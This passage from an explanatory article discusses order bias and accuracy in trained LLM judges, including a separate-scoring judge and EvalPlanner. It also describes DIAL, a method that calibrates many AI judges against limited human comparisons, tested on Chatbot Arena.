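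Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version of the 8B judge that scores each answer separately. It gave the correct answer the higher score on 53.8% of pairs in the large set and tied on 9.4%. They present this as an advantage over side-by-side judging, but the separate judge again has to be right only once per pair, not in both orders. If ties count as half right, its accuracy is about 58.5%, almost the same as the 58.3% that the strictly rewarded judge averages over its two orders.

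The stricter reward made verdicts more consistent but not more accurate on average. The judge trained with it averaged 58.3% accuracy, compared with 58.8% for the judge trained on both orders with the basic reward. Some of the verdicts that had changed with the order became right in both orders, and others became wrong in both. By subtraction, the share of pairs that the judge got wrong in both orders rose from at most 24% to about 27%.

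An older trained judge, EvalPlanner-Llama-8B, shows the same problem more clearly. It changed only 25.7% of its verdicts on this set when the answers were reordered, fewer than the strictly rewarded judge, but it was right in both orders on only 37.3% of pairs. A low rate of changed verdicts doesn't show that a judge is accurate, since a judge that always chose the longer answer would never change its verdict.

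Finding such errors requires a standard outside the judge. *DIAL* uses a limited number of human comparisons, after first removing the order bonuses. It estimates what the judges' rankings have in common and adjusts the result toward the human preferences, giving the judges less weight when they predict those preferences poorly. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers, fewer than 800 human comparisons alone were sometimes too few to rank the 20 models. With all 21 judges, *DIAL* agreed closely with a separate human ranking even when it used few human comparisons. When Cai and colleagues cut the machine verdicts to 2,000, a version that relied on the judges' common ranking hardly improved as they added human comparisons, while the version that could revise that ranking kept improving.
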